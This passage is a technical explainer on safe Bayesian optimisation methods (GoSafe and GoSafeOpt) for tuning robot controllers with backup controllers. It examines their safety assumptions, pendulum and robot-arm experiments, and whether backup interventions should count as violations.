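2. It starts the machine in other states as well, to learn which controllers are safe from which states. The result is a region of states for which a suitable backup is known.
3. It tries settings anywhere in the range, including uncertified ones, and watches the state throughout. If the state reaches the border of the known region, a backup controller takes over.

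When a trial in the third stage finishes without an intervention, the search adds the setting to the certified set and returns to the first stage to explore around that setting.

GoSafe's safety theorem extends SafeOpt's guarantee to every moment of every trial, but it also assumes that the state is monitored continuously. Real sensors only sample the state at intervals, so the practical version intervenes when the state comes within a distance $\eta$ of the border. The user has to choose $\eta$ to suit the machine's speed and the sampling rate. If it is too small, the state may cross the border between two samples.

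The team tested GoSafe by tuning two controller gains on a Furuta pendulum. The constraint barred the rod and the horizontal arm from turning more than 90 degrees from their reference positions. The pendulum moved for 20 milliseconds between measurements, compared with the 1 millisecond that is typical in robotics. After 20 trials in the first stage and 100 in the second, the algorithm began its global search. Most trials in this search would have been unsafe, but the backup ended them early and kept the rod balanced. The search eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller than the first. The team ran the whole procedure several times, and the rod never fell.

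For comparison, Baumann and colleagues twice ran expected improvement with constraints, the type of search that also allowed risky strokes in the hockey task. The first run had 10 failures and found its best controller after 28 trials, and the second had 7 failures and found its best after 18. If each run ended once it had found that controller, more than a third of the trials in each failed.

These figures show that the pendulum was easy to destabilize, which makes GoSafe's record more convincing. They do not isolate the benefit of the backup, because the team also gave the comparison method a length scale of 0.1, ten times GoSafe's, to make it explore faster. The comparison method found a similar controller in far fewer trials.

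When the backup intervenes, the algorithm gets no result for the setting it was testing. On the pendulum, the software recorded made-up values instead, with safety at 0, exactly the threshold, and reward at 0, below that of any completed trial. This keeps the search from repeating the setting, even though it might have been harmless, since the backup takes over before anything has gone wrong. The theoretical version of GoSafe accounts for this by keeping a list of interrupted settings and removing a setting if newly learned backups would have let its trial continue.

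### What a backup controller has to assume

GoSafe divides the possible states into a grid, which becomes impractical for machines with more than about three state variables. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) avoids the grid by collecting backup controllers from ordinary safe trials. A controller that stayed within the limits after passing through a state should do so again from that state, however the machine got there. *GoSafeOpt* therefore stores every state it measures in a safe trial, together with the controller in use.

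During a trial with an uncertified setting, the software compares the current state $x$ with the stored states. It lets the trial continue only if some stored state $x_s$, with its controller $a_s$, satisfies

$$l_n(a_s, i) \ge L_x\big(\lVert x - x_s\rVert + \Xi\big) \quad \text{for every safety function } i$$

Here $l_n(a_s,i)$ is the lower confidence bound on the backup controller's safety margin. $L_x$ limits how quickly the margin can change with the state, and $\Xi$ is the furthest the state can move before the next measurement. If the lower bound is 0.3, $L_x$ is 1 and $\Xi$ is 0.05, the trial may continue as long as the machine is within 0.25 of the stored state.

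Suppose the machine can actually move by 0.4 between measurements. When it is 0.2 from the stored state, the software lets the trial continue. By the next measurement the distance may be 0.6, which exceeds the backup's margin of 0.3, so recovery is no longer guaranteed. The software would have followed its rule correctly, but with a wrong value of $\Xi$.

Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that $\Xi$ can be hard to estimate and suggest using a simulator or careful experiments, for example with the initial safe controller. But that controller usually moves the machine gently, while the trials that need a backup involve controllers that may move it much faster. $\Xi$ has to cover any command those controllers could give.

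The proof allows for sensor noise by adding a further distance $d$ to $\Xi$, and accepts a small probability $\delta_2$ on each check that $d is too small. With 100 checks per second and a $\delta_2$ of 0.0001, a ten-second trial would have a 9.5% chance of at least one check where $d$ is too small, if the errors were independent. Most such checks would cause no violation, because the machine is usually far from its limits.

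The argument for reusing a backup also requires the measured state to include everything that affects the next movement. A robot arm may have the same measured position and speed on two occasions but a different amount of flex in one of its joints. A backup that worked the first time could then fail the second time.

The guarantee also does not cover every type of limit. The safety function has to be the smallest value of some quantity along the trial, such as the distance to an obstacle. Sukhija and colleagues exclude limits on quantities that add up over a trial, because the machine may already have used too much of the allowance when the backup takes over. The motor's energy limit is of this type. If a trial had used 80,000 units when the backup took over, and the backup needed another 30,000 to finish safely, the total of 110,000 would exceed the limit of 100,000. A team could try to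 solve this by treating the energy used so far as part of the machine's state.

### The robot arm and the wall

On hardware, GoSafeOpt tuned three stiffness factors of a Franka robot arm that had to follow a path past a wall. Each factor could range from 0 to 1.2, where 1 was the manufacturer's value, and the search started with all three at 0.6. The arm reported its state 250 times per second, and the software checked 100 times per second whether to intervene. The relevant interval for $\Xi$ was therefore 10 milliseconds, in which an arm moving at one metre per second travels one centimetre.

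Sukhija and colleagues ran GoSafeOpt and a swarm version of SafeOpt that had no backup three times each, with 50 trials per run. Neither method violated the distance limit. GoSafeOpt found a controller that followed the path better, with a stiffness of 1.2 in two directions. In at least one trial, an uncertified controller drove the arm towards the wall and a backup steered it away.

That trial shows that the switching worked in practice, but not that the arm would otherwise have hit the wall, because the rule is designed to act early. Ordinary SafeOpt had no violations either, so the experiment gives more support to the claim that GoSafeOpt finds better controllers than to any claim that it is safer.

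To save computing time, the hardware test also used fixed distances to stored states instead of the inequality in the proof. It used one distance for states with a large safety margin and another for states with a smaller margin. The team defined these distances through the kernel's correlations. They note that suitable distances can preserve the safety guarantee, but which distances are suitable still depends on $L_x$ and $\Xi$. They took a plausible range for the model settings from a simulator and refined most of these settings in controlled experiments on the arm. They fixed the confidence factor at 3.

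In one simulated task with 20 runs of 200 trials, GoSafeOpt was safe in 99.9% of trials on average, so about four of the 4,000 trials were unsafe. All of these occurred in the stage that tests certified settings, when the backup was inactive. GoSafeOpt monitors only uncertified trials because the theorem already covers the certified ones. A team that has already built the monitor could leave it on in every trial, so that the backup can intervene if the GP's intervals are wrong.

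Some errors in the GP would still affect such a monitor, because it decides when to intervene using the same GP's lower bounds. A wrong kernel could make both the certificate and the backup look safer than they are. This error affects the backup less because the machine has already run that controller, so its lower bound depends less on extrapolation. An interlock that reads a current or pressure sensor directly does not depend on the GP.

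### Should an intervention count as a violation?

Sukhija and colleagues define an experiment as safe if the machine stays within every limit throughout, even if different controllers act in different parts of it. A trial that the backup rescues therefore counts as safe, although the algorithm marks the tested setting as failed. This definition is reasonable because no limit has been crossed and the safety guarantee covers the whole machine, including its backup. The intervention may also have been unnecessary, and counting every intervention as a violation would make a cautious monitor look worse than one that intervenes only at the last moment.

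One reason to count interventions is that the result depends on the backup working every time. If a backup fails in one of every hundred interventions, a search with two interventions has a 2% chance of an accident, and a search with 40 has a 33% chance. Both would usually report zero violations. Interventions can also take time or wear out the machine. At the proton accelerator, the team rightly defined an interlock as a violation, because it meant the beam loss had reached the limit that the search was supposed to avoid.

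An intervention should count as evidence against the safety guarantee only if the algorithm had certified the setting as safe. GoSafe's global search tries settings that the algorithm never predicted were safe, so interventions there are not evidence against its confidence intervals. They are part of the method, and in the pendulum experiment they ended most of the global trials without a single fall. If a monitor has to stop a certified trial, the intervals may well have been wrong, even though the machine is undamaged. Without a monitor, only an accident would have revealed the error.
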